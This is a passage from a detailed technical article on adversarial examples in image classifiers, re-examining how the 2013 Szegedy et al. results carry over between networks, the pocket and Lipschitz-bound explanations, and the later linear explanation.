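| Convolutional, MNIST | none | 0.090 (Tabacof and Valle), 0.095 (Gu and Rigazio) |
| Convolutional, ImageNet | 0.0065 (AlexNet) | 0.0075 (OverFeat, Tabacof and Valle), 0.0107 (VGG16, Bell) |

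On MNIST, the later values are 14 to 48 percent higher than the originals. The networks were not identical, which may account for some of the difference. For example, the network with 100 units per layer in *Persistent Classification* had a test error of 2.7 percent, compared with 1.64 percent for the original. The later results roughly reproduced the size of the perturbations, but the original gap between 0.058 and 0.065 is too small to support any conclusion about wider layers.

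The later work also allows a rough estimate of the missing error bars. Tabacof and Valle's average of 1.9 grey levels for OverFeat had a standard deviation of 2.0, so some photographs needed several times the average change and others almost none. If AlexNet's 64 examples varied as much, their reported average of 1.7 grey levels would have a standard error of 0.25 (2.0 divided by the square root of 64).

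## Whether other networks made the same mistakes

The search built each adversarial example from the gradients of one network. Szegedy and colleagues then tested the altered images on networks that had not been used to make them. They called it natural to expect that a change tuned to one network would have little effect on another, because a second network trained on the same digits starts from different random weights and ends up with different ones.

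"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) reported that "a relatively large fraction" of the adversarial examples made for one network also fooled other networks. This happened with networks that had different settings or a different architecture, which the paper called cross-model generalization, and with networks trained on entirely different data, which it called cross-training-set generalization.

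The tests counted any wrong label as an error. If the program altered a 3 so that the first network classified it as an 8, and the second network classified it as a 5, the example counted as carrying over. The results therefore show how often the second network was also wrong, not how often it gave the same wrong label. Carlini and Wagner later measured the two rates separately. The tests also covered only MNIST digits and networks without convolutional layers. The paper has no results for the "ostrich" photographs on a second network.

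### Six classifiers and each other's examples

The first experiment used all six digit classifiers from the distortion table above. The team made a set of adversarial examples for each classifier from training images, then tested each set on the other five. In the table below, each row is a set of images and each column is a classifier tested on them. The last two rows give the error rates without an attack.

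| Images made for | Distortion | Linear, weak decay | Linear, medium decay | Linear, strong decay | 100 units per layer | 200 units per layer | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak decay | 0.062 | 100% | 11.7% | 22.7% | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| Linear, medium decay | 0.1 | 87.1% | 100% | 35.2% | 35.9% | 27.3% | 9.8% |
| Linear, strong decay | 0.14 | 71.9% | 76.2% | 100% | 48.1% | 47% | 34.4% |
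| 100 units per layer | 0.058 | 28.9% | 13.7% | 21.1% | 100% | 6.6% | 2% |
| 200 units per layer | 0.065 | 38.2% | 14% | 23.8% | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% |
| Autoencoder | 0.086 | 23.4% | 16% | 24.8% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% |
| No one (Gaussian noise) | 0.1 | 5.0% | 10.1% | 18.3% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |
| No one (unaltered) | 0 | 6.7% | 10% | 21.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |

Outside the diagonal, error rates under attack range from 2 to 87 percent. Some of that spread is unrelated to shared weaknesses, because the classifiers also differed in how often they misread unaltered images. The linear classifier with strong decay misread 21.1 percent of the images made for the 100-unit network and 21.2 percent of the unaltered images, so the attack did not raise its error rate. The linear classifier with weak decay misread 28.9 percent of the same altered images but only 6.7 percent of the unaltered ones, so most of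 its errors came from the attack.

The changes also differed in size, which complicates the comparison. Images made for the strongly decayed linear classifier had a distortion of 0.14, more than twice what a direct attack on either of the two sigmoid networks needed. They fooled those networks (which have two hidden layers and are named after the S-shaped function their units apply) 47 to 48 percent of the time. Images made for the 100-unit network had a distortion of only 0.058, and they fooled the other sigmoid network 6.6 percent of the time and the autoencoder-based classifier 2 percent. Szegedy and colleagues remarked that the autoencoder-based classifier seemed the most resilient, but a direct attack on it needed an average distortion of 0.086, so for many of those images probably no change of 0.058 would have fooled it.

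The images at 0.14 raise a further doubt, because changes that large can turn some digits into others. If a second network then classifies the image as the new digit, it isn't making much of a mistake. The paper prints altered digits for the linear classifier with weak decay and for the 200-unit network but none for this network, so readers can't check whether its digits changed in this way.

Two comparisons in the table avoid most of these problems. The three classifiers with hidden layers made almost no errors on unaltered training images, and the six cross-model rates among them range from 2 to 20 percent, with an average of 8. The second comparison uses images made for the linear classifier with medium decay, at a distortion of 0.1. The sigmoid networks misclassified 35.9 and 27.3 percent of these images, but made no errors on images with Gaussian noise of the same size. This is the experiment's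 best evidence that adversarial images carry over between models, because neither the size of the distortion nor the networks' ordinary errors can explain the result.

### Why the direction of the test matters

A simple example shows why results for the same two classifiers can differ so much depending on which one the attacker starts from. The classifier from the earlier two-pixel example computes 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 1 and labels an image "light" if the score is positive. The image (0.6, 0.7) scores 3.6, and the shortest change that reaches the boundary has length 0.72. A second classifier computes 4x₁ + 3x₂ − 0.9. It also gives this image a score of 3.6, its boundary is also 0.72 away, and its weights point in nearly the same direction, 16 degrees from those of the first.

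The shortest change for the first classifier turns the image into (0.168, 0.124). The second classifier gives that image a score of 0.144 and labels it light, so the example does not carry over, even though the two classifiers are almost the same. If the attacker makes the change a tenth longer, the image becomes (0.125, 0.066), the second score falls to −0.20, and both classifiers label it dark.

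For two linear classifiers in general, a change of length |r| made for the first moves the image a distance |r| cos θ towards the boundary of the second, where θ is the angle between their weight vectors. The second classifier gives the wrong label when

|r| cos θ > d₂

with d₂ the distance from the original image to its own boundary. If the change only just reaches the first boundary and both boundaries are equally far away, it can carry over only when the two directions coincide. If the change is 2.4 times as long as d₂, which is the ratio of 0.14 to 0.058, any angle below about 65 degrees will do. In the opposite direction the ratio is 0.41, and no angle is small enough.

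Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a version of this rule that applies approximately to any classifier with gradients. For a small change of length ε, the second model's loss rises by about ε × cos θ × G, where θ is now the angle between the two models' input gradients and G is the length of the second model's gradient. For a given image, θ is the same whichever model the attacker starts from. If attacks with equal ε transfer better in one direction than the other, the difference therefore has to come from G, which measures how sensitive the second model is to changes in its input.

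The two sigmoid networks fit this pattern. Images made for the 200-unit network, which needed the larger changes, fooled the 100-unit network 20.3 percent of the time, three times the rate at which images made for the 100-unit network fooled the 200-unit one. But images made for the autoencoder-based classifier fooled the 100-unit network less than half as often as those made for the 200-unit network, even though their distortion was larger, 0.086 against 0.065. The directions of their changes must have been less effective against the 100-unit network.

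Demontis and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment that helps explain the high rates for strong weight decay. They trained several types of classifier to tell MNIST 8s from 9s, with a strongly and a weakly regularized version of each type that had similar test accuracy. Each target model was trained on 5,900 digits and each source model on 5,900 different ones, and the experiment was repeated over ten splits of the data. Every attack had the same L2 norm limit, yet the strongly regularized models were still better sources on average. The high rates of 2013 were therefore probably not due only to larger changes to the images. Demontis and colleagues attribute the advantage to smoother functions that vary less from one training set to the next, which makes an attack on one model less likely to depend on a quirk of that model.

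### Networks trained on separate halves of the data

The first experiment left an obvious objection open. All six classifiers had learned from the same digits, and the altered images came from that training set too, so the shared errors might have been a product of those particular examples. Szegedy and colleagues therefore split the 60,000 training images into two halves of 30,000 with no image in common and trained three networks:

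- Network A had two hidden layers of 100 units and learned from the first half.
- Network B had hidden layers of 123 and 456 units and also learned from the first half.
- Network C had the same layers as A and learned from the second half.

Each network's error rate was zero on its own half, 2.3 to 2.5 percent on the other half and about 2 percent on the test set. This time the team altered test images, which none of the networks had seen. The three networks had similar minimum distortions, from 0.058 to 0.062, and similar error rates on unaltered images, so these results are much easier to compare than the earlier ones.

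| Made for | Read by | What differs | Error at minimum distortion (about 0.06) | Error at distortion 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | layer sizes | 26.2% | 98% |
| B | A | layer sizes | 6.25% | 96% |
| A | C | training half | 5.9% | 43% |
| C | A | training half | 8.2% | 27% |
| B | C | both | 5.1% | 22% |
| C | B | both | 8.2% | 50% |
| No one (Gaussian noise) | A, B and C | | 2.2 to 2.6% | 2.6 to 2.8% |

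Two networks with identical layers but separate training data misclassified 5.9 and 8.2 percent of each other's adversarial examples, which were made with the smallest distortion that fooled the original network. Noise of about the same size produced error rates of 2.2 to 2.6 percent, barely above the ordinary test error. The adversarial examples therefore caused errors two to four times as often as noise, but more than 90 percent of them failed to fool the other network.

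The paper describes the altered images as the test set, which has 10,000 digits, but the reported error rates suggest a much smaller sample. All six cross-network rates at minimum distortion, including one given as 6.25 percent, equal a whole number of errors out of 256. In the first experiment, the same is true of 25 of the 30 cross-model rates after rounding, where chance would produce about 8. If the sample was 256 images, then 5.9 percent means 15 errors and 8.2 percent means 21, compared with about 6 expected from noise. Those counts would be enough to show an effect, but not to rank 5.9 against 8.2 or to conclude anything from the difference between 5.1 and 5.9.

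### The enlarged perturbations

For the right-hand column of the table, Szegedy and colleagues kept the direction of each perturbation and made it longer. The new image was

x + 0.1 (x′ − x) / ‖x′ − x‖₂

where x′ is the original adversarial example. Read literally, this formula would shrink the changes. Dividing a perturbation by its L2 norm gives a length of 1, and multiplying by 0.1 gives a length of 0.1, while the original perturbations had an average length of about 1.7. A distortion of 0.1 means a length of 2.8 for these digits, so the formula is presumably missing a factor of 28.

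The paper also says that this step magnifies the distortion by 40 percent on average, from 0.06 to 0.1, but that is an increase of about 67 percent. The 40 percent figure may come from working backward, since 0.06 is 40 percent less than 0.1. The enlargement also varied between images, because the formula gives every perturbation the same final size. A perturbation that started at 0.04 became two and a half times as large, while one that started at 0.09 grew by only a ninth.

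With the larger changes, A and C misread 27 and 43 percent of each other's examples, while noise at 0.1 still caused only 2.6 to 2.8 percent errors. The linear rule above predicts such a jump. When two boundaries are equally far away, a change that just reaches the first almost never crosses the second, but one 1.67 times as long crosses it whenever the angle is below about 53 degrees. This is only a rough guide, because real networks have curved boundaries and the distance varies from image to image, but it explains how a modest increase in size could multiply the error rate by three to seven.

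The enlarged examples also separate the effect of training data from that of layer size. A and B, which shared a training half, misclassified 96 to 98 percent of each other's examples despite their different layer sizes. Networks trained on separate halves misclassified at most 50 percent of each other's examples. Among these pairs, changing the layer sizes made no consistent difference. The two rates average 35 percent for A and C, which had the same layer sizes, and 36 percent for B and C, which had different ones. This evidence is suggestive at best because each network was trained only once, but it fits the paper's comment that effectiveness "decreases considerably" on a separate training set.

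Carlini and Wagner did a similar experiment in 2016. They trained two MNIST models, each on half of the training data. They had their search continue until the wrong label's score, before softmax, beat every other score by a chosen margin κ, rather than stretching finished perturbations. The share of examples that fooled the second model rose linearly as κ went from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100 percent. An adversarial example that barely fools one model is less likely to fool another, and the minimum-distortion search of 2013 was designed to produce such examples.

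### Was it "a relatively large fraction"?

The claim overstates the results for the separate training halves at minimum distortion, where 5 to 8 percent of the examples carried over, but it fits the enlarged examples, where 22 to 50 percent did. For cross-model generalization, how well it fits depends heavily on the pair of networks, and the results for strong weight decay differ greatly from those for the 100-unit network. The list of settings that supposedly made no difference also includes the initial weights, but neither experiment compares two networks that differ only in those weights.

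The paper's claims are more careful elsewhere. The introduction calls the examples "statistically hard" for other networks, and the abstract says only that a perturbation "can" fool a network trained on different data. The results support both statements, and they also support Szegedy and colleagues' argument that adversarial examples are not just the result of overfitting to one model or one training sample. If the perturbations exploited only accidents of a single training run, they would have done no better than noise against network C, but at a distortion of 0.1 they did 8 to 16 times better. Both halves of the training data came from the same collection of digits, however, so the argument covers "different data" only in the sense of other images of the same kind. The paper did not explain why separately trained networks should share weak directions, a question that the linear explanation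 addressed a year later.

Carry-over between current image models is just as uneven. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,000 photographs altered to fool ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with no colour value changed by more than 16/255. A basic attack of ten gradient steps fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6 percent of them, but succeeded on only 36.5 percent against VGG-16, another convolutional network, and 7.5 percent against ViT, a transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. GRA, a method designed for carry-over, succeeded on 84.6 percent against VGG-16 and 46.3 percent against ViT. The limit of 16/255 allows a distortion of up to 0.063, nearly ten times the AlexNet average, so these tests are closer to the enlarged examples than to the minimal ones. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) used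 the same limit and another method designed for carry-over. Ordinarily trained models labelled only 33 percent of the photographs correctly when the attack came from a different ordinarily trained model. Shared training data still makes carry-over more likely. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) tested 60 detectors of faked face images on each other's adversarial examples, counting only fakes that the receiving detector had caught before the attack. The average success rate was 7 percent with one attack and 20 percent with another, and it was higher between detectors with the same architecture or training data. When a fake counted as missed if any one of its many altered versions fooled the target, the rate was 64 percent, even without versions made using detectors that shared the target's architecture or had seen all of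 its training fakes.

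## The first explanations: rare pockets and unstable layers

Szegedy and colleagues offered two partial explanations for their results. The first is that misclassified images sit in rare "pockets" scattered among correctly classified ones. The second is that each layer of a network can amplify a small change to its input, and several layers in a row can amplify it a great deal.

### Rare errors near every image

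The search found a misclassified image close to every digit it started from, even in a network that misread only 2 percent of test digits. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that such images are so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, but are scattered so widely that one lies near virtually every test image. They compared these images to the rational numbers, the fractions of whole numbers. A number drawn at random between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being rational, but every point on the line has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it.

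The comparison can't hold literally, because a continuous network that classifies an image correctly by a clear margin also classifies all images close enough to it correctly. A looser version works. If intervals one millionth wide are marked around every multiple of 0.01, they cover about one ten-thousandth of the line between 0 and 1. A random number on that line rarely lands in an interval, but it is always within 0.005 of one of them. The pockets would have to be arranged like this in 784 dimensions or more.

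Szegedy and colleagues called this only a "possible explanation". They said they did not deeply understand how often such images occur, and they left the question to future research.

Adversarial images would be rare in test sets under almost any explanation, because the people who build test sets don't add computed specks to the digits. The further claim that the errors form many small regions rather than a few large ones needs evidence.

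### A flat boundary also defeats random search

The main evidence for the pocket explanation was that random noise seldom produces adversarial examples. But a classifier without pockets resists random noise just as well.

For the network with 100 units per layer, the average adversarial perturbation had an L2 norm of 1.62. Suppose that its decision boundary is flat, lies 1.62 away from an image, and has nothing but errors on the far side. The errors then fill half of the space, which is about as far from a rare pocket as a region can get. If Gaussian noise has standard deviation σ per pixel, only the part of it that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part is a single Gaussian number with the same standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. The probability of crossing is therefore

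Φ(−1.62 / σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

| Noise per pixel (σ) | Typical L2 length of the noise | Chance of crossing the flat boundary | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.8 | about 10⁻⁵⁹ | 0% |
| 0.3 | 8.4 | about 3 in 100 million | 5% |
| 1 | 28 | 5% | 49% |

The first two rates were measured on this network. The third comes from the noisy digits printed in the paper, which does not name the network that classified them.

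Noise at 0.1 moves the image a distance of 2.8, well over 1.62, but the image almost never crosses the boundary because nearly all of the movement is parallel to it. Errors under noise would be rare with a flat boundary too, so their rarity isn't evidence for pockets.

With stronger noise, the measured errors are far above the flat prediction, partly because 1.62 is an average and some digits are closer to a boundary. A digit 0.4 away would almost never cross with noise of 0.1 but would cross about 9 percent of the time with noise of 0.3. More than half of the digits would have to be that close to produce a 5 percent error rate, though, so this is probably not the whole reason.

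The classifier can also mistake a digit for any of nine others. If the boundaries with all nine were equally close, the 5 percent in the last row could rise to at most 47 percent, but most of them are presumably further away. Curvature matters too, because noise of length 8.4 or 28 moves the image many times further than the distance to the nearest boundary, and that far out the boundary may have bent or met another.

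Clipping is another possible explanation. If the team clipped noisy pixel values to the range between black and white, noise could only brighten a black pixel, by 0.12 on average when σ is 0.3. Over 600 black pixels, that average brightening alone has an L2 length of about 2.9, and it doesn't cancel out as ordinary noise does. Scattered pockets could also add errors, so these figures don't rule them out.

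The paper's linear classifiers are a better control because they cannot have pockets. The images that a linear classifier gives the same label fill a single convex region, which cannot have holes. Yet noise of 0.1 barely changed the error rate of the linear classifier with medium weight decay, while adversarial changes of the same average size fooled it every time.

High accuracy also doesn't require errors near each image to be rare. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) built an example from small square images that contain one vertical or one horizontal line. They made every pixel slightly brighter in the vertical images and slightly darker in the horizontal ones. For 5 by 5 images and a shift of 0.02, the pixels add up to 5.5 in every vertical image and 4.5 in every horizontal one. A linear classifier that compares this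 total with 5 has a single flat boundary and makes no mistakes on these images. But darkening every pixel of a vertical image by just over 0.02, an L2 distance of about 0.1, makes the classifier label it horizontal, though a person still sees the same vertical line. Brightening a horizontal image by the same amount causes the opposite error.

### Random directions in deep networks

Real networks have curved boundaries, so the calculation for flat boundaries may not apply to them. Fawzi and colleagues showed in 2015 that for linear classifiers, random noise must be longer than the worst-case perturbation to change the classification, by a factor proportional to √d, where d is the number of pixel values. The value of √d is about 28 for an MNIST digit and nearly 400 for an ImageNet photograph. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended this result to any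 classifier whose boundaries curve little enough.

They also studied a case between random and worst-case noise. The attacker looks for the shortest perturbation that changes the classification, but can combine only m randomly chosen directions. If the boundary is nearly flat, this perturbation should be about √(d/m) times as long as the unrestricted one, where d is the number of pixel values. If m is one hundredth of d, it should be about 10 times as long.

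The team tested this on 1,000 images for each of four trained networks, two of them for ImageNet. When the perturbations were restricted to one hundredth of the directions, their average length was between 10.4 and 11 times the unrestricted length. There would be no reason to expect such a regular relationship if adversarial examples lay in small, scattered pockets. However, the team did not measure fractions smaller than one hundredth, and it illustrated the case of a single random direction only with a picture of a cauliflower.

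The theorem's condition on curvature is also strict. For one random direction and 784 pixels, the boundary must be so flat that the largest ball fitting against it has a radius at least 3,900 times the image's distance from the boundary. The team judged flatness from two-dimensional slices through the boundary, which cannot show the worst curvature across all directions. The measured ratios are therefore stronger evidence than the theorem. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) later extended the analysis to Gaussian noise and other kinds of random noise.

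In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) used the flat-boundary formula to calculate the distance to the boundary from the error rate in noise. If noise of standard deviation σ causes errors with probability μ, a flat boundary must lie at a distance of −σΦ⁻¹(μ). An error rate of 1 percent at σ = 0.1 implies an error only 0.23 away. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images with 3,072 values each, noise of that strength has a typical length of 5.54, 24 times as far.

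For each test image, the team found the noise level that caused 1 percent errors, then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent, an attack that takes many small gradient steps. Most results for the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks were close to the distance predicted for a flat boundary. In the slices they printed, the errors found by noise and by the attack belonged to the same connected region. Individual images can differ from the prediction. For a photograph of a panda, the formula predicted a distance of 0.246, based on how often noise made the network classify it as a miniature poodle. A targeted attack found an error at 0.189, and an untargeted one found another at 0.024.

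Ford and colleagues also applied a theorem that supports part of the pocket explanation. If noise produces an error with probability μ below one half, at least half of the noisy images lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, whatever the shape of the set of errors. A flat boundary keeps the errors furthest away. Errors can therefore be rare and still lie near most noisy images, as Szegedy and colleagues supposed, but this is a general property of high-dimensional noise and doesn't require the errors to be scattered.

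### Noise around the adversarial images

The studies above start from ordinary images, while Tabacof and Valle explored the space around adversarial images. If an adversarial image sits in a tiny pocket, a little noise should move it out of that pocket.

They added Gaussian noise to each adversarial image 100 times at every noise level and recorded whether the classifier gave the original label, the adversarial label or another. The noise variance ranged from 1/32 to 32 times the variance of the adversarial perturbation.

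Tabacof and Valle concluded that many adversarial images occupy relatively dense regions of pixel space. Noise removed the adversarial label completely only when it was considerably stronger than the perturbation that had produced the image, especially for OverFeat, the ImageNet network. Results varied widely between images. For OverFeat, almost every image either kept its label in all 100 noisy copies or lost it in all of them, while the MNIST results were more gradual. Tabacof and Valle suggested that the dense regions help explain why the images fool other networks, since a slightly different boundary would still leave them on the wrong side.

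They also found that the regions around the original images were much more stable, and took this as a sign that the adversarial regions are less well behaved. A flat boundary would produce the same asymmetry, because the original is the full length of the perturbation away from the boundary and the adversarial image is only just past it. But a single flat boundary would leave about half of the noisy copies on the wrong side however strong the noise became. The adversarial regions must therefore end in many directions, or change to other labels.

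The experiment rules out small round pockets, because noise as long as the perturbation would almost always carry an image out of a ball whose radius is half that length. It is much weaker evidence against thin layers, because random noise moves an image only slightly in any one direction, which is also why it rarely produces adversarial examples. On MNIST, noise as long as the perturbation moves an image about 1/28 of that length in any one direction. If a digit sat at the centre of a layer a tenth as thick as the perturbation is long, most noisy copies of it would stay inside the layer.

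The 2013 paper itself contains some evidence against thin layers. When Szegedy and colleagues stretched their perturbations from a distortion of about 0.06 to 0.1, the attacked networks still misclassified every image. If the layers were thin, the longer step should often have carried the image out the far side. But this checks only one longer step length, and a stretched image might have entered a different region of errors. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) later tested many step lengths along such lines and found that the errors occurred in long unbroken stretches, "not in fine pockets".

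### How much a layer can stretch a change

The second explanation starts from the fact that a tiny change in the pixels produces a large change in the network's output. Szegedy and colleagues calculated an upper limit on this growth, layer by layer. The Lipschitz constant of a layer is the most by which it can multiply the distance between two inputs. If φ is the layer and L is its constant, then for every input x and every change r,

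‖φ(x + r) − φ(x)‖ ≤ L‖r‖

A typical layer in AlexNet computes max(0, Wx + b), with a weight matrix W and a list of offsets b. The limit on its constant takes three steps:

1. Replacing negative numbers with zero never increases the distance between two numbers, so the output changes by no more than the sum Wx + b does.
2. The offsets are the same for both inputs and cancel, which leaves a change of Wr.
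3. The length of Wr is at most the largest singular value of W times the length of r. The largest singular value is, by definition, the most that the matrix can stretch any vector.

The layer's constant is therefore at most the largest singular value of its weights. The next layer can stretch distances by at most its own constant, so multiplying the layers' constants gives a bound for the whole network. Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest number in each small patch, never increases distances, so it contributes a factor of 1.

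A convolution is also a matrix multiplication, but the full matrix is enormous. The Fourier transform splits it into a separate small matrix for each spatial frequency. The layer's largest singular value is the largest one found among these small matrices. For AlexNet's first layer, each small matrix has 96 rows and 48 columns.

| AlexNet layer | Upper bound | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
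| Convolutional 2 | 10 | 27.5 |
| Convolutional 3 | 7 | 192.5 |
| Convolutional 4 | 7.5 | 1,444 |
| Convolutional 5 | 11 | 15,881 |
| Fully connected 1 | 3.12 | 49,550 |
| Fully connected 2 | 4 | 198,198 |
| Fully connected 3 | 4 | 792,792 |

The paper lists bounds for individual layers but does not multiply them. Their product, about 790,000, leaves out the contrast-normalization layers, which rescale a layer's outputs according to their overall size. Each of these would multiply the product by a factor that depends on a constant in its formula and can be above or below 1.

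### Why a large bound proves nothing

Under this bound, AlexNet's scores cannot change by more than about 790,000 times the length of the perturbation, but there may be no perturbation that comes close to this limit. Szegedy and colleagues warned that large bounds do not imply adversarial examples.

The product can be far too large even with two layers. If the first layer multiplies one input by 10 and the other by 0.1, and the second layer does the reverse, together they multiply each input by 1. But each layer has a constant of 10, so the product is 100. The product is accurate only if the direction each layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most.

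*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) credits the 2013 paper with the first upper bound of this kind and examines how loose it is. Computing the true constant is NP-hard even for a network with two layers, so there is probably no efficient way to do it. For networks with only two inputs, however, Scaman and Virmaux could estimate it very accurately by checking a fine grid of points. With 4 layers, the product was 33 and the grid estimate was 6.6. With 10 layers, the product was 19,248 and the grid estimate was 17.1, so the bound was more than 1,000 times too high.

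*On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) makes a similar comparison for the five convolutional layers of another trained AlexNet. The layer bounds multiply to about 2,510. For very small changes to each of 500 ImageNet photographs, the greatest stretching ranged from 0.2 to 1.6. The product of the bounds is more than a thousand times the largest of these measurements, although the true constant may be higher than this sample shows.

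The first layer of that network had a constant of 0.26, so it shrank every change in its input. Szegedy and colleagues had concluded from their value of 2.75 that instabilities can appear as early as the first layer. That may be true of their weights, but an accurate AlexNet evidently does not need an unstable first layer.

Published bounds for all of AlexNet also differ widely. Scaman and Virmaux got about 36 million from the product, using different weights, and 5.5 million from a finer method that takes neighbouring layers in pairs. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) reports 174 million for AlexNet using the same finer method. A global bound is also an odd explanation for errors close to particular images, as Shalizi objected in his *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks"*.

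### What a small bound guarantees

A small bound does not by itself rule out adversarial examples, although Szegedy and colleagues wrote that small bounds, unlike large ones, guarantee that none can appear. Dividing the weights and offsets of AlexNet's last layer by a million would lower the bound to 0.79, but every adversarial example would still work because all the scores would shrink together, as with the linear classifiers and weight decay.

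The bound has to be small compared with the margin, which is the gap between the highest score and the second highest. A perturbation r changes the list of scores by at most L‖r‖ in L2 norm, and this can narrow the gap between two of them by at most √2 L‖r‖. The label therefore cannot change as long as

‖r‖ < margin / (√2 L)

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives a general theorem of this kind that also covers other norms. With a bound of 790,000 and a margin of, say, 10, the guaranteed distance is about 0.000009. Changing one colour value of one pixel by a single grey level moves the image much farther, by 0.004.

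Szegedy and colleagues proposed adding a penalty on each layer's bound during training. They hoped it would reduce errors on ordinary images but reported no experiment. A year later, Gu and Rigazio introduced a similar penalty on each layer's sensitivity. Limits on singular values also had other uses. Scaman and Virmaux cite work that used them to train an image-generating network on ImageNet.

Later researchers have mostly built the limit into the network instead of encouraging it with a penalty. One method uses orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. All their singular values are 1, so the product of the constants is 1 at any depth, and the mismatch in the two-layer example can't arise. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of such designs. The main attraction of these designs is that the guarantee requires only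 one pass through the network. The program computes the scores, takes the margin and divides it by a constant.

Such networks have been hard to keep accurate and to make large. In *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025) note that more accurate ways of limiting the Lipschitz constant often rely on a large optimization problem over the whole network, which scales poorly. They replace it with smaller problems for the separate layers and report competitive accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

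In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks with 1 to 2 billion parameters on ImageNet while holding the Lipschitz constant at 1. They measured certified accuracy, the share of images that a network labels correctly and is guaranteed to label the same way after any change of length up to ε. At ε = 1, they improved on earlier networks of this type by up to 8 percent. If ε is an L2 distance with pixels from 0 to 1, as is usual in this field, a distance of 1 is less than half the average length of the perturbations that fooled AlexNet in 2013.

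## The linear explanation

In a paper first posted in December 2014, Goodfellow, Szegedy and Jonathon Shlens, a colleague at Google, argued that deep networks misclassify adversarial examples because they behave too much like linear models. They were revisiting a result from a year earlier, when Szegedy and colleagues fooled all three linear classifiers they tested, even though a linear classifier has no pockets of error and no stack of layers to amplify a change. Earlier speculation had blamed adversarial examples on extreme nonlinearity combined with overfitting.

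### How small changes add up

A linear model gives an image with n pixel values the score w·x, the weighted sum of those values. Adding a perturbation r changes the score by

w·r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_n r_n

Suppose that an attacker may change each pixel by at most ε. The first term can then be no larger than ε|w₁|, and the attacker reaches that maximum by brightening the pixel if its weight is positive and darkening it if the weight is negative. The same goes for every other pixel. The best perturbation is therefore r = ε sign(w), where sign(w) replaces each weight with +1 or −1. If m is the average absolute weight, the score rises by

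w·r = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_n|) = εmn

The max norm of this perturbation is ε regardless of the number of pixels, but its effect on the score grows in proportion to n, as long as m does not shrink as n grows.

An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If m is 0.01 and every value changes by one grey level, so that ε = 1/255, the score moves by about 5.9. If the attacker picked the signs at random, most of the contributions would cancel. With weights that all have size 0.01, the typical change would be εm√n, or about 0.015, which is 388 times smaller.

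With two classes, w can stand for the difference between their weight vectors, so w·x is the gap between their scores, ignoring constant offsets. A change of 5.9 is enough to switch the classification if the gap is smaller than 5.9. A softmax classifier that is 99 percent sure of the correct class has a gap of 4.6. Reducing that gap by 5.9 gives the wrong class a probability of about 79 percent.

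The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) makes this condition explicit. Moving every pixel by 2|w·x| / (mn) in the right direction exactly reverses the score. For a gap of 4.6 and the weights above, that is 0.006 per pixel, or 1.6 grey levels. The change is small only because the score is small compared with the sum of the absolute weights. The two-pixel classifier from earlier, with the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 1, does not have this weakness. Its absolute weights add to 7, so an image with a score of 3.6 reaches the boundary only when both pixels darken by 0.51, half the range from black to white.

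Goodfellow and colleagues based the limit on each pixel's change on the precision of image files. An 8-bit file discards differences smaller than one grey level, so a sensible classifier should ignore them too. A linear model cannot ignore them, because it sums whatever aligns with its weights, even if other patterns in the image are much stronger. They called this "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside a picture.

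They tested the argument on a logistic regression model, a linear classifier with two classes, trained to distinguish MNIST 3s from 7s. The model misclassified 1.6 percent of ordinary digits and 99 percent of digits perturbed with ε = 0.25. The signs of the weights are the same for every image, so the attacker can use a single pattern, subtracting it from all digits of one class and adding it to all digits of the other. A person would not readily connect this pattern with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

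### A linear classifier on photographs

In March 2015 the computer-vision researcher Andrej Karpathy published *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* on his blog to show that a classifier can be fooled on photographs, a harder case than digits, even if it has no depth or convolution. He shrank 1.2 million ImageNet photographs to 64 by 64 pixels and trained a softmax classifier directly on the 12,288 values of each, which took a few tens of minutes on one graphics processor. The classifier had 12.3 million weights, one vector of 12,288 for each of the 1,000 classes.

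Karpathy didn't need backpropagation to fool the linear classifier, because the gradient of a linear score with respect to the image is just the weight vector. To make the classifier label a photograph "goldfish", he added a fraction of the goldfish weights to the image. This also worked when he started from random noise.

His smallest example has ten inputs and weights of +1 or −1. The score is −3, which gives class 1 a probability of 5 percent. Moving every input by 0.5 in the direction of its weight adds 10 × 0.5 = 5 to the score, which raises the probability to 88 percent. The inputs have an average size of 2.3, so 0.5 is not a tiny change. With 12,288 inputs and weights of the same size, changing each input by only 0.0004 would also add about 5 to the score.

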